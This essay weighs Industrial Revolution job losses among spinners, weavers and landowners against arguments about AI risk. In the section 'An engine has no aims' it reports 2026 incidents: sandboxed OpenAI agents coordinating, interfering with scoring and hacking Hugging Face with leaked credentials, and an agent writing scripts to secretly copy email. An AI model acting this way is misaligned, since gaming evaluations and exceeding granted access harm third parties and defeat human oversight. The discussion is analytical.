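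The Luddites, who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, mostly attacked hand-operated equipment. *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* (DJangi, 2025) describes a raid on knitting frames at Arnold, near Nottingham, in March 1811. Knitters had used such frames for two centuries, but they objected to employers using them to make poor goods with cheap labour. In Yorkshire, the men who finished woollen cloth with hand shears broke the machines that were replacing them. Luddites targeted steam looms mainly in Lancashire, where crowds attacked factories at Middleton and Westhoughton in 1812. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected regions, and in January 1813 a commission at York sentenced 17 men to death.

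In *The machine breakers*, the historian Eric Hobsbawm describes some machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot", a way to put pressure on an employer when workers had no legal union. He disputes the common view that it was pointless resistance to change. His description fits the knitters well, since they wanted better terms in a trade that already used machines.

### The hand spinners

Before factories, spinning wool, flax and cotton at home was probably the largest employment in Britain outside agriculture. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the population, did this work around 1770. Nearly all were women, along with some children. His earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), estimates that up to 20 per cent of all women and children did it.

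Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to 2,000 hours around 1780, and larger, power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795.

Nobody collected unemployment statistics, so Schneider used observers' accounts of work in particular places. The agricultural writer Arthur Young, who toured England around 1770, found work for women almost everywhere and spinning in more than half of the places he described. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied to the Poor Law Commission's 1834 survey about their poor, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 per cent reported none. Schneider also matched Young's places with the same parishes in 1834. More than 40 per cent had spinning in Young's time, and none did by 1834. Farming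 had also changed, so the comparison doesn't show that machines caused every job loss, but several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked.

The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, thought that growing trade soon absorbed the displaced spinners and that this was why riots against spinning machinery ended after 1779. They may be right about Lancashire, where weaving was expanding, but their view is hard to reconcile with the parish replies from elsewhere. In the 1851 census, the new textile factories employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. By Schneider's count, about 7.5 per cent of the population would have had to find other work.

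Most spinners had fitted the work around farm labour, so losing it left many of them without earnings for months of the year, and their husbands' wages had to cover more. Allen blames the loss of spinning for much of the poverty of farm labourers' families, who went from white bread, beef and beer to potatoes and porridge. An older economic history, *The Industrial Revolution*, judged the failure of spinning a more widespread and serious evil than the weavers' distress. But Humphries and Schneider remark in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* that the handloom weaver became one of the tragic heroes of British economic history, while the spinner went missing from it.

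### The handloom weavers

Cheap machine-spun yarn created a boom in weaving. Most figures for the cotton weavers are based on those the statistician George Henry Wood published in 1910. Allen uses Wood's numbers from 1806 onwards and estimates the earlier ones from the supply of yarn.

| Year | Share of cloth woven by power | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | – | – | 37,000 |
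| 1792 | – | – | 95,000 |
| 1806 | 0% | Hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | 108,894 | 188,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

Wood's estimates of the number of weavers rise from 164,000 in 1801 to a peak of 240,000 in about 1820. Popular accounts sometimes put the peak too early. DJangi, for example, gives 250,000 weavers around 1800.

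Estimates of how many weavers one machine replaced vary widely. Acemoglu and Johnson cite the historian David Landes, who drew on an 1835 book by Edward Baines. Landes wrote that by the mid-1820s a power loom could do up to seven and a half times the work of a handloom, so a boy minding two power looms could match up to fifteen cottage weavers. Knowable Magazine equates a single power loom with 10 to 20 hand weavers. The totals in the table imply a much smaller gap. In 1832, 100,000 power looms wove 55 per cent of the cloth and 227,000 hand weavers wove the rest, so an average power loom did the work of slightly less than three weavers. Someone minding two looms would have done the work of five or six. Landes's figures are upper limits, and they probably compare a good machine with slow cottage weavers.

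The fall in earnings is better documented. In Wood's series, which Acemoglu and Johnson use, a handloom weaver earned 240 old pence (one pound) a week in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Cotton factory workers earned about 120 pence in both 1806 and 1820. A weaving family of six near Colne, in Lancashire, could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, 25 in 1819 and 12 in 1833, of which less than 8 remained after rent and loom repairs. Earnings fell even though weavers worked longer hours. They reputedly worked four days a week in the good years, and by the 1830s they worked six days of 14 to 16 hours.

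Some of this evidence comes from weavers who were petitioning Parliament for help and had reason to exaggerate. But the Hammonds found the same picture in reports from people with no sympathy for the weavers, and the broad decline is not in serious dispute.

Steam-powered looms alone probably don't explain the fall in handloom weavers' earnings. Earnings more than halved between 1806 and 1820, but power looms still wove only a tenth of the cloth in 1820. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of weavers rose by 56,000 over the same period, which must have pushed down what each could charge. Power looms probably did the most harm after 1820, when they removed any chance that earnings would recover.

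Allen argues that the weavers' prosperity also helped bring about the power loom. From 1793 to 1817 they earned on average 93 per cent more than they would have if the pay pattern of the 1770s had continued. High wages kept the price of cloth high, so manufacturers could profit from a loom as slow as Horrocks's. Without the boom, Allen calculates, cloth would have sold for 245 pence a piece instead of 300, and a power loom would have needed twice the speed to break even. Inventors didn't reach that speed until about 1820, after years of experience with looms already in use. Allen checks his argument against Ulster, where linen manufacturers could have used much the same looms in the 1840s but kept to hand weaving while labour was cheap. They mechanised in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had raised wages.

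### How long recovery took

While the weavers suffered, most other workers gained little for a long time, according to Allen (2009) in *Engels' pause*. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent, but the average real wage (adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described it in 1845.

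Allen attributes the pause in wage growth to a shortage of capital. The new techniques needed buildings and machines, which were scarce, so the return on capital rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved and invested part of their profits, so on this account the pause helped finance industrialisation. Once investment had caught up with the technology, wages rose along with output.

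Crafts disputes much of this. Using newer national accounts, he estimates that output per worker grew by about 38 per cent from 1780 to 1840. Allen's own price index also gives a wage rise of 18 per cent, compared with the usual estimate of 12. In the fifty years to 1820, output per worker grew by only 16 per cent and real wages by 12, so he argues that wages grew slowly mainly because the economy grew slowly.

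Crafts also thinks Allen was wrong about who received the gains. Workers spent most of their wages on food and rent, while many of their employers sold cloth, which was getting cheaper. A wage that bought hardly any more bread could therefore still require the employer to sell more cloth to pay it. When Crafts measures wages against the price of what the economy produced, labour's share of national income changes little. The share of profits rose from 17 per cent in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but at the expense of land rents.

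Other estimates of the rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840 are higher still. The economic historian Gregory Clark puts it at 46.5 per cent, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf put it at 35 per cent. Much of the gap between Clark's estimate and Allen's comes from their choice of price index, but Acemoglu and Johnson show that weavers' earnings collapsed on either index.

Most historians agree that average real wages were rising steadily by about 1840. A weaver who was 25 in 1806 would by then have been close to 60. If he was still at his loom, he did not share in the rise, since by the middle of the century building labourers in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as hand weavers, according to Allen. Some weavers did leave the trade, as their number fell from 227,000 to 60,000 between 1832 and 1845, too fast for deaths alone to explain, and cotton factories were hiring. But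 factories preferred women and children, and a man who got a factory job could expect to earn about half of what he had earned in 1806. The gains went mostly to the weavers' children and grandchildren.

### Income and way of life

In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the historian E. P. Thompson was willing to grant that average consumption rose slightly between 1790 and 1840, but he argued that people can consume more while becoming less happy or less free. He wrote that most people were better off in 1840 than fifty years earlier, but had suffered the improvement "as a catastrophic experience".

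Acemoglu and Johnson quote a description of the weavers' life in the loom-shop. Children wound bobbins, older ones watched for faults, and the wife took a turn at the loom. People talked and sang as they worked, and the family could eat its meals, however poor, when it chose. A weaver who entered the mill gave up control of his time and became a "hand". He also had to live in a factory town. Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, and in parts of the city 33 privies served 7,095 people.

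Karl Polanyi went further in *The Great Transformation* (1944), arguing that a social calamity is primarily cultural and that income or population figures can't measure it. In his view, people are ruined when the institutions that gave them a place and a purpose collapse, and economic exploitation may be only a secondary part of the harm. He compared English labourers with colonised peoples, citing the United States' division of tribal land into individual plots after 1887. The Native Americans who received plots gained in market terms, but he thought the policy almost destroyed them. His view is close to Lear's account of the Crow.

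Polanyi's order of events doesn't fit the handloom weavers well. Their income collapsed while they were still weaving at home with their families, and Thompson says they resisted the factories until poverty forced them to give in. Polanyi's claim applies better to people already in the mills, whose money wages held steady but who had to eat when someone else decided.

The usual reply is that the old life was already poor and harsh. Humphries and Schneider find that hand spinning was badly paid. By Allen's figures, a Manchester weaver in 1768, before the boom, earned only about 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage. Children worked in the loom-shop too. The cotton weavers' way of life was also not especially old. Their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, so most of the families weaving in 1820 must have joined the trade within the previous forty years. Machine spinning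 had created their work, and their golden age lasted about a generation.

The hand weavers' way of life could still have been a good one, and their behaviour suggests that they thought so. Acemoglu and Johnson report that Hobsbawm believed tens of thousands accepted starvation wages at home because they found factory life intolerable. Their staying at home is weak evidence for the years before 1820, because factories had only about 11,000 weaving jobs for 240,000 hand weavers. It is stronger evidence for the 1820s, when factory work was expanding and paid better but the number of hand weavers barely fell. Even then, older men may have stayed at their looms because no mill would hire them.

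### The landowners

Karl Marx made the best-known claim about how steam affected the upper end of society. In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), he wrote that the hand-mill gives a society with the feudal lord, and "the steam-mill, society with the industrial capitalist". He meant that how people produce things largely determines which class dominates. Allen (2016), in *Technological Change, Marxist Contradictions and Institutional Revolutions*, explains the fuller theory Marx set out in 1859, in which new techniques conflict with existing institutions until the institutions change.

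Taken literally, Marx's line overstates the role of steam. Arkwright was an industrial capitalist who used water wheels, and feudal lords had owned water-mills for centuries. Marx is more convincing if the point is about who could afford the machines, since a family could own a jenny but hardly a factory. Cotton spinners told a parliamentary committee in 1780 that the jennies were in the hands of the poor and the patent machines, such as Arkwright's, were mostly in the hands of the rich.

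Marx was right that industrialists rose, but landowners lost their position slowly. Before 1832, fewer than one man in ten could vote, and landowners dominated Parliament. The 1832 Reform Act gave seats to industrial towns such as Manchester, and in 1846 a Parliament still made up mostly of landowners repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept grain prices and therefore rents high. Rent's share of national income declined gradually over the century, but Allen finds that real land rents rose slowly. A typical landowner thus grew somewhat richer, while manufacturers grew richer much faster. Some landowners also had coal under their fields or owned land that a growing town needed.

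The worst harm to the great landed families came after 1870, when Britain imported large amounts of American wheat and prices fell. Steam did cause this, because railways and steamships had made the grain cheap to transport. The House of Lords, where these families sat, lost its power to veto most laws in 1911, more than 140 years after Watt's steam engine patent.

### The three groups compared

All three groups lost something to economic change rather than to killing or forced dispersal, but they did not all come to an end.

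| | Hand spinners | Handloom weavers | Landowners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the members survive? | Mostly, on lower family incomes | Mostly, many in severe poverty | Yes |
| Did the group survive? | No, as a paid occupation | No; Wood counts 3,000 in cotton by 1862 | Yes, with less power |
| Was the loss permanent? | Yes for the trade; women's paid work recovered very late | Yes | Yes for their political dominance |
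| Did descendants gain? | In income, after two generations or more | In income, mostly from the middle of the century | Many stayed rich but lost rank relative to others |

The weavers are the clearest case of a group-relative existential loss, at least in districts where families organised their lives around the loom. The landowners are the weakest case, because they went on owning land and collecting rent, which is all that Marx's definition of the class requires. They did lose their lead over everyone else, but that counts as the end of a ruling class only if ruling is part of the definition of the class.

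Many more people lost work in spinning than in weaving, but few women had spinning as their only occupation, and it may not have made them a group in the way that weaving did in a Lancashire village. The lasting damage was perhaps to women as earners. Schneider thinks the loss of spinning helped produce the family that lives on a man's wage, and he notes that women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. A spinner's great-granddaughter probably ate better and owned more clothes than the spinner had, but she was less likely to have earned money of her own.

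## The argument that past alarms about technology were wrong

Steam power ended some livelihoods without ever threatening the human race, and people who doubt the warnings about AI often take comfort from that. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the danger that AI will wipe out humanity as overestimated, and sets the fear beside earlier existential fears about the steam engine and nuclear energy. The reasoning behind such comparisons goes roughly like this:

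1. People feared earlier technologies.
2. Humanity came through all of them, and most people's descendants were better off.
3. AI is another technology of the same kind.
4. Therefore the fear of AI is probably mistaken.

Past false alarms are often a good reason to doubt a new one, as when someone has heard ten false fire alarms in the same building. But an alarm was false only if what people feared didn't happen. A weaver who feared for his trade in 1812 wasn't predicting human extinction, so humanity's survival doesn't show that he was wrong.

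### Coffee and the telephone

The popular version of the argument compares fears of AI doom to past fears of coffee. According to algon33, the AI researcher Yann LeCun made this comparison, and Daniel Jeffries has defended this kind of argument. HumanProgress' *Pessimists Archive Podcast Ep 9 Coffee* quotes a proclamation of December 1675 in which Charles II of England ordered coffee houses to close from January, because they had "produced very evil and dangerous effects" and led tradesmen to waste their time. Because coffee now seems harmless, the comparison makes people who worry about AI look as foolish as the king.

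Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in 2024 that one failed alarm proves almost nothing, since everybody already knew that some alarms fail. He then considered more charitable readings of the coffee story. If it is a reminder that alarms *can* be wrong, it counts only against the few people who are completely certain that AI is dangerous. It might instead be meant as one example of many, alongside the panics over marijuana and violent video games. But people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin until these had done great harm. Anyone who uses the rule "alarms are usually wrong" has to show that overreaction is more common than underreaction. Alexander doubts that anyone has made that count, and suspects that it may be impossible.

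He also considered whether the story could be one small piece of evidence among many. We could learn a little from an example drawn at random from all past alarms, but next to nothing from one picked because it suits the conclusion.

Alexander noticed the same weakness in an argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. This shows that a great expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but, like the coffee story, it provides little evidence about superintelligence.

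The count that Alexander asks for would have four parts, and stories about foolish alarm fill only one of them.

| | Serious harm followed | Little harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| People were alarmed | Machines in the textile trades | Violent video games |
| People were calm, or not alarmed enough | Tobacco, leaded petrol | The telephone |

The telephone is in the lower row because Andrew Heisel, whose New York Times article Currier (2026) excerpts, found no evidence of panic about it. He reviewed over 40,000 articles, including every headline about the telephone that a newspaper database held from the technology's first thirty years. So people don't fear every new technology. If harm were as common among technologies that caused no alarm as among those that did, alarm would be evidence of neither danger nor safety, and past fears about technology would add nothing to the argument.

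Alexander's reply refutes the argument from the coffee story alone. It is less effective against the argument that humanity has survived every technology so far, which does not rely on past alarms.

### Alarms that came true

Even the coffee story is a doubtful example of a false alarm. Rulers feared that coffee houses would foster revolution, and Alexander notes that people who organised in them contributed to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. The Glorious Revolution drove Charles II's brother from the throne thirteen years after Charles's proclamation. Alexander's claim is modest, but the king had seen a real danger to rulers.

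In *The doomers were right* (2025), algon33 says much the same about the whole list of supposedly foolish alarms. Machines did put textile workers out of work. Books did make people care less about memorising things, as Socrates had warned. Easier divorce did lead to many more divorces, as some opponents had feared. The blogger thinks most of these changes were worth it on balance, but that judgement relies on present-day values. People of the past might think our lives poorer because we no longer recite poetry or sing together for entertainment.

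The harm to textile workers is well documented, but the post gives no evidence for its claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. People can also blame a technology for a change that had already begun, as one reader of the post objected.

A Venetian case is more useful because one man raised two alarms at once. In the early 1470s, according to Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, the monk and scribe Filippo de Strata asked the Doge to act against the printing press. As a monk, he complained that cheap books were teaching girls about sin from Ovid, and as a scribe, that printers were ruining people who lived by copying manuscripts. Both things happened, but hardly anyone today counts the first as a harm, and the second was a disaster only for the scribes and the monasteries they worked for. A historian who calls de Strata's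 warnings a false alarm is judging them by their effect on society in general, when they were about his trade and his morals.

The reader who objected about causes also made a more serious criticism, that predicting moral decline is different from predicting extinction. People who predicted moral decline have often been right by their own standards, while those who predicted the end of the world have, in modern times, always been wrong, though this doesn't make it irrational to worry about nuclear war. The fear that AI will kill everyone is a prediction of extinction, so accurate warnings about books and divorce don't support it.

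This criticism applies equally to the reassuring argument. If the accurate warnings about social change aren't evidence that extinction is more likely, the inaccurate ones aren't evidence that it is less likely, and the coffee example is irrelevant. The same reader mentions a case between the two kinds. Someone in thirteenth-century China who predicted that the Mongols would destroy his entire society might have been right, although humanity was never in danger.

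### Counting revolutions

One could set the alarms aside and count only outcomes. A simple way to turn a count into a probability is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule gives the chance that it will happen in the next trial as

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The rule comes from assuming that every value of the unknown probability *p*, from 0 to 1, is equally likely at the start. Each value is then weighted by the probability it gives the record, *p<sup>s</sup>*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*s*</sup>, and the formula gives the weighted average of *p*.

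Suppose that there have been five technological revolutions (say farming, writing, metalworking, fossil-fuelled industry, and electricity with computing) and a hundred important technologies.

| What one counts | Trials | Times it happened | Estimate for the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, per revolution | 5 | 0 | 1/7, about 14% |
| Human extinction, per technology | 100 | 0 | 1/102, about 1% |
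| The end of some group's way of life, per revolution | 5 | 5 | 6/7, about 86% |

All three estimates describe the same history. The first two use different reference classes, or sets of past cases, while the third is about some group rather than humanity. It can therefore be correct to read this history as reassuring and also correct to read it as alarming.

The figures 1/7 and 1/102 differ partly because the first is the risk from a whole technological revolution and the second is the risk from a single technology. If five revolutions contained a hundred technologies, they contained an average of twenty each, and a sixth revolution of the same size would bring twenty more chances of disaster. After a hundred safe technologies, the rule gives a probability of 101/121 that the next twenty will be safe too. The probability of extinction is therefore 20/121, or about 17 per cent, which is close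 to 1/7. The choice between the two figures depends on whether AI is comparable to a single invention, like the bicycle, or to the whole of industrialisation, and counting past technologies can't settle that.

None of these numbers is reliable as a forecast. With no trials, the rule gives 1/2, so just before farming began it would have put the chance that farming would kill everyone at 50 per cent. Five trials are too few to correct such an odd starting point. Another standard starting assumption, which gives more weight to values of *p* near 0 and 1, lowers the estimate from 1/7 to 1/12 on the same evidence.

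The rule also assumes that the trials are alike. Ploughs and power looms could not have killed everyone, so surviving them is weak evidence that people would survive a technology that might be able to. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) makes a related objection to the claim that old patterns of innovation will repeat with AI, arguing that more capable technologies are likely to bring bigger problems.

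The figure of 6/7 is based on a score of five out of five, which is nearly guaranteed by definition, since people call a change a technological revolution partly because it overturned many people's ways of life. The figure is also only the chance that *some* group will lose its way of life, so it doesn't estimate the risk to any particular group, such as translators.

### Only survivors can count

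Another reason to be suspicious of a record with no human extinctions is that nobody would be here to keep it if an earlier technology had killed everyone. The count of past human extinctions will therefore always be zero, however dangerous the past was.

Philosophers dispute how much this matters, and a small example shows why. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that technological revolutions carry no risk of extinction or that each carries a one-in-two risk. If they are risky, the chance of surviving five is 1/32. By ordinary reasoning from the evidence, surviving five therefore lowers the probability that they are risky from 1/2 to 1/33. But if we say that anyone looking back is certain to find that humanity survived, whether or not revolutions are risky, then our survival is not evidence either way, and the probability stays at 1/2.

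In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave the name *anthropic shadow* to the part of history that nobody could have lived to observe, and argued that it leads us to underestimate some catastrophic risks. The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), agrees that we could not have discovered an extinction in our own past but denies that this biases the estimate. An older example by the philosopher John Leslie helps explain how that could be. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and all of them miss. He could never have observed the other outcome, yet he would be right to suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, people are more likely to be here to look back if the revolutions were safe, so our survival is some evidence that they were.

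Much of the disagreement is about whether our own existence can count as evidence. People who say it can't have trouble explaining the example of the prisoner. If it can, then on one common way of working this out, we may have to favour theories simply because they imply more observers, which many philosophers find hard to believe. The prisoner example seems strong enough that a long record of survival should count for something, but a record of only five revolutions would count for little on either view.

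The problem arises only with events that leave no witnesses. Other people recorded the end of handloom weaving, and would have done so even if every weaver had died. If the record of lost ways of life is biased, it probably includes too few of them, because some groups must have vanished without anyone writing it down.

### Why AI might follow the usual pattern

A count of past false alarms doesn't explain why the next technology should resemble the earlier ones. The strongest form of the argument, made by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), offers a reason. They argue that a technology's benefits and harms come mainly from its use, and that use spreads slowly.

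"AI as Normal Technology" separates invention (new methods), innovation (products built on those methods), adoption (the decision to use a product) and diffusion (its spread through society), and says each stage has its own limits on speed. Electricity took nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work before they gained much. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of work hours. This slowness gives companies, courts and regulators time to respond, and the argument is meant to hold even if AI improves very quickly.

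A later guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. The guide compares AI to electricity and predicts profound effects. It also acknowledges that the whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

On extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no organisation would let an AI system make important decisions before it had performed reliably in less important ones. A system that took its orders absurdly literally would fail those earlier tests. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero but could find out through research. They give the example of the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers estimated that it had about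 a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the matter. A risk that is speculative in this sense isn't necessarily small, and may be worth investigating.

The main limit of Narayanan and Kapoor's account is that it describes what they call the median outcome and leaves out military AI. Existential risk concerns the worst outcomes, which may be unlikely. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) treats median and worst outcomes separately. It also cites history as reassurance, saying that industrialisation and other upheavals "ultimately became governable", but it compares AI's extreme risks to those of nuclear weapons and recommends preparing for them. A reader can accept Narayanan and Kapoor's view of offices and hospitals over the next twenty years and still be unsure about the risk of extinction.

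### If AI is normal, who gets hurt?

In 2026 a forum writer accepted the comparison with earlier revolutions but drew a much gloomier conclusion from it. The writer claimed that farming and industry, the two largest technological revolutions, both harmed the vast majority of the people they immediately affected. The benefits were real but came later. This claim concerns the people alive during the change, rather than humanity as a whole or a single trade.

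Several of the figures are doubtful. The writer says that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840. That can't be right, since by Schneider's count the new textile factories employed less than 1 per cent of the population in 1851. Perhaps the writer was thinking of the share of *workers* in industry of every kind, including small workshops, mines and building sites.

The post also puts the bad phase of industrialisation at close to 100 years. This seems too long for wages, since Allen's pause lasted only from about 1780 to 1840. A century is easier to defend for health in the towns. The writer credits much of the improvement to London's sewers and the Public Health Act, and London finished its main sewers only in 1875, the year Parliament passed the Act. The claim about the "vast majority" is also doubtful, because average real wages rose between 1780 and 1840 on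 every estimate, though only slightly on some. It is true of the hand spinners and weavers, but nobody has shown that it is true of most people in Britain.

According to the post, farming brought about ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives, nearly the whole time between the first farmers and the first factories. A peasant born five thousand years after people began to farm was not living through a transition in any ordinary sense. Without farming, there would have been far fewer people to suffer.

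The writer acknowledges some weaknesses, including that the two main examples inspired the view and so can't also test it. To widen the sample, the writer asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations, then asked whether each had been bad for most people at first, which the writer admits was a leading question. Vaccines, sanitation and infection control are exceptions that helped people almost at once. The writer suggests this is because technologies of production and coordination tend to strengthen people who are already powerful, whereas medicine helps patients directly.

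A more modest version survives these corrections. Large changes in how people produce things have often harmed many of those who lived through them, sometimes for the rest of their lives. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, since they cite the harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality of the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for AI. They consider such harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. Of the three premises above, this evidence affects the claim that humanity came through, which is less comforting because it leaves open which humans did.

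### An engine has no aims

The most direct objection to calling AI another technology of the same kind is that a steam engine doesn't pursue goals. Steam engines could be very dangerous, and Narayanan and Kapoor list nineteenth-century American steamboats among the industries where competition undermined safety until regulators stepped in. But when an engineer shut the valve, the engine stopped. AI agents, which are programs that take a series of steps towards a goal with little human help, can look for another way to reach the goal when one way is blocked.

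The best-known case happened in July 2026. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI gave its agents cybersecurity tasks in separate sandboxes, or closed test environments, and expected each to work alone. Some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The agents found a way to communicate, divided up the work, tried to interfere with the scoring and got onto the internet. Hundreds of them then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. They had not been trained to steal passwords, but according to Mint's *Agentic AI can be given access to digital public infrastructure*, they came across leaked credentials in an online archive while looking for something else and used them. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed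 suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July.

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a smaller case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. After its context (the material it was working from) was reset, an agent wrote scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI thinks the behaviour may be a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but it isn't sure.

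Some people still call such systems tools. In TechRadar's *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’* (2026), Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable says that the models have no agency, malice or free will. He argues that an agent that behaves unpredictably is almost always doing what it was optimised to do, through a shortcut its developers didn't foresee, and that calling it rogue lets them escape blame. Montel's company sells security, so he has an interest in treating this as a security problem, but he is right that nobody needs to believe the agents wanted anything.

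However, in describing it this way he concedes most of what the objection needs. A power loom doesn't find shortcuts. It does one task, known to the mill-owner in advance, until it breaks. The important difference is that an agent can find means nobody chose for it, whether or not it has anything like a wish. Montel's account also fits the July break-in better than it fits the email scripts, since OpenAI is still uncertain what produced the scripts.

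*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Silicon Prairies, 2026) recalls the Morris worm, which may be a better precedent than the steam engine. In November 1988 a graduate student released a program to measure the size of the early internet, and a bug made it spread to some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network. Software had no aims then either, but its maker still lost control of it. The damage led institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks, as the reassuring argument would predict. But the worm only repeated a fixed procedure, while OpenAI's agents in July worked out a plan as they went along.

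The incidents have changed Narayanan and Kapoor's position somewhat. In 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without solving alignment did not seem particularly hard. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, September 2026), they say that control is not a solved problem and will keep up with the agents only if companies invest in it. They still think known precautions would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they admit that they were too confident companies would take them and paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. The second admission affects their central argument that slow diffusion gives society time to react, because that argument concerns harms from widespread use, and the July agents did their damage during a test.

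None of this shows that AI could cause human extinction. Russell sees a "significant loss of control" in the July case and fears something similar in financial markets. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did. They take this as support for their view that warnings will arrive while the problems are still small. Their argument is somewhat reassuring, but it has the same weakness as the count of past extinctions. People catch the agents that hide badly, so the known cases would look clumsy whether or not any agent had hidden well.

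## The argument that fear of AI is fear of losing our own way of life

People who warn about AI mostly say that it could kill everyone. Robin Hanson thinks that much of their fear comes from an older fear that whoever comes after us will be more powerful than we are and will care about different things. If he is right, a landowner in 1800 who foresaw industrial society would have had about as much reason to be afraid as they do.

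### Descendants with different values

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon warned in their paper *Intelligence Explosion* that advanced AI might destroy what people value as a side effect of pursuing something else. Hanson replied with a five-step argument in a 2012 comment on the paper.

1. Human capacity has grown throughout history, and the growth has sped up in a few big jumps, from primates to humans, then to farming, then to industry.
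2. Values have changed too, and changed faster when capacity grew faster. Genes carried many of the early changes, and culture carries most of them now.
3. Lifespans have stayed constant or lengthened, so each person lives through more change than their ancestors did. Old people increasingly share the world with younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike.
4. Our descendants will therefore outmatch us and disagree with us, whether they are machines or "biological meat".
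5. So the worry about AI is mostly a worry about descendants, and very little of it depends on their being artificial.

To show this, Hanson quoted a passage about machines that outdo people at manufacturing, science and strategy and have no reason to bargain with them. He replaced "machines" and "AI" with "descendants", and the passage still made sense. The process he describes is usually called *value drift*, in which people's values change over generations into ones that earlier people would not endorse.

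Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* recounts a debate in which Hanson gave the AI researcher Katja Grace the example of farming. Farming taught people hierarchy and obedience, but as they grew richer they partly went back to the values of foragers. Hanson thinks people now behave like extreme farmers at work and like foragers outside it, where they enjoy travel, art and democracy. If he is right, some of what farming displaced was not lost permanently.

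Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, used the argument against a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict that superhuman AI would kill everyone. As he paraphrases them, nobody can tell from an AI's training what it will want once it is far more powerful, and most of what it could want would lead it to kill us. Hanson objects that this reasoning would prove "way too much", because selection and training also shape human descendants. Some people replied that AI might change faster than humans, or that human desires are harder to reshape. He answered that culture makes humans quite pliable and that their values could also change fast. He doesn't see why clock time should matter rather than how much the people concerned live through.

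He still has to explain why AI frightens people more than their own great-grandchildren do. In his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he attributes the difference partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to "simply fear of change", which grows because nobody knows what future AIs will be like. He calls the result "othering", or treating a group with suspicion because it seems dangerously different.

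Hanson accepts that value drift could bring down a civilisation, but he denies that this danger is specific to AI. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* summarises his later view that modern culture changes quickly, has little variety and faces too little selection pressure to weed out bad changes. He expects population to fall and innovation to stop in about 50 to 100 years, and compares the outcome to the fall of Rome.

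### The dilemma

Suppose the landowner could look at Britain two centuries later. The descendants of his labourers vote and don't defer to anyone, married women own property, the churches are half empty, and land is mainly an investment. He might well think that everything worth having had gone. The comparison turns Hanson's argument into a dilemma:

- If replacing a society's values with very different ones is an existential catastrophe, then industrialisation was one, judged by the values it replaced.
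- If industrialisation was not an existential catastrophe, then replacing our values isn't enough to make AI one.

Most people would choose the second option, and those who also fear AI then have to say what else would be wrong with it.

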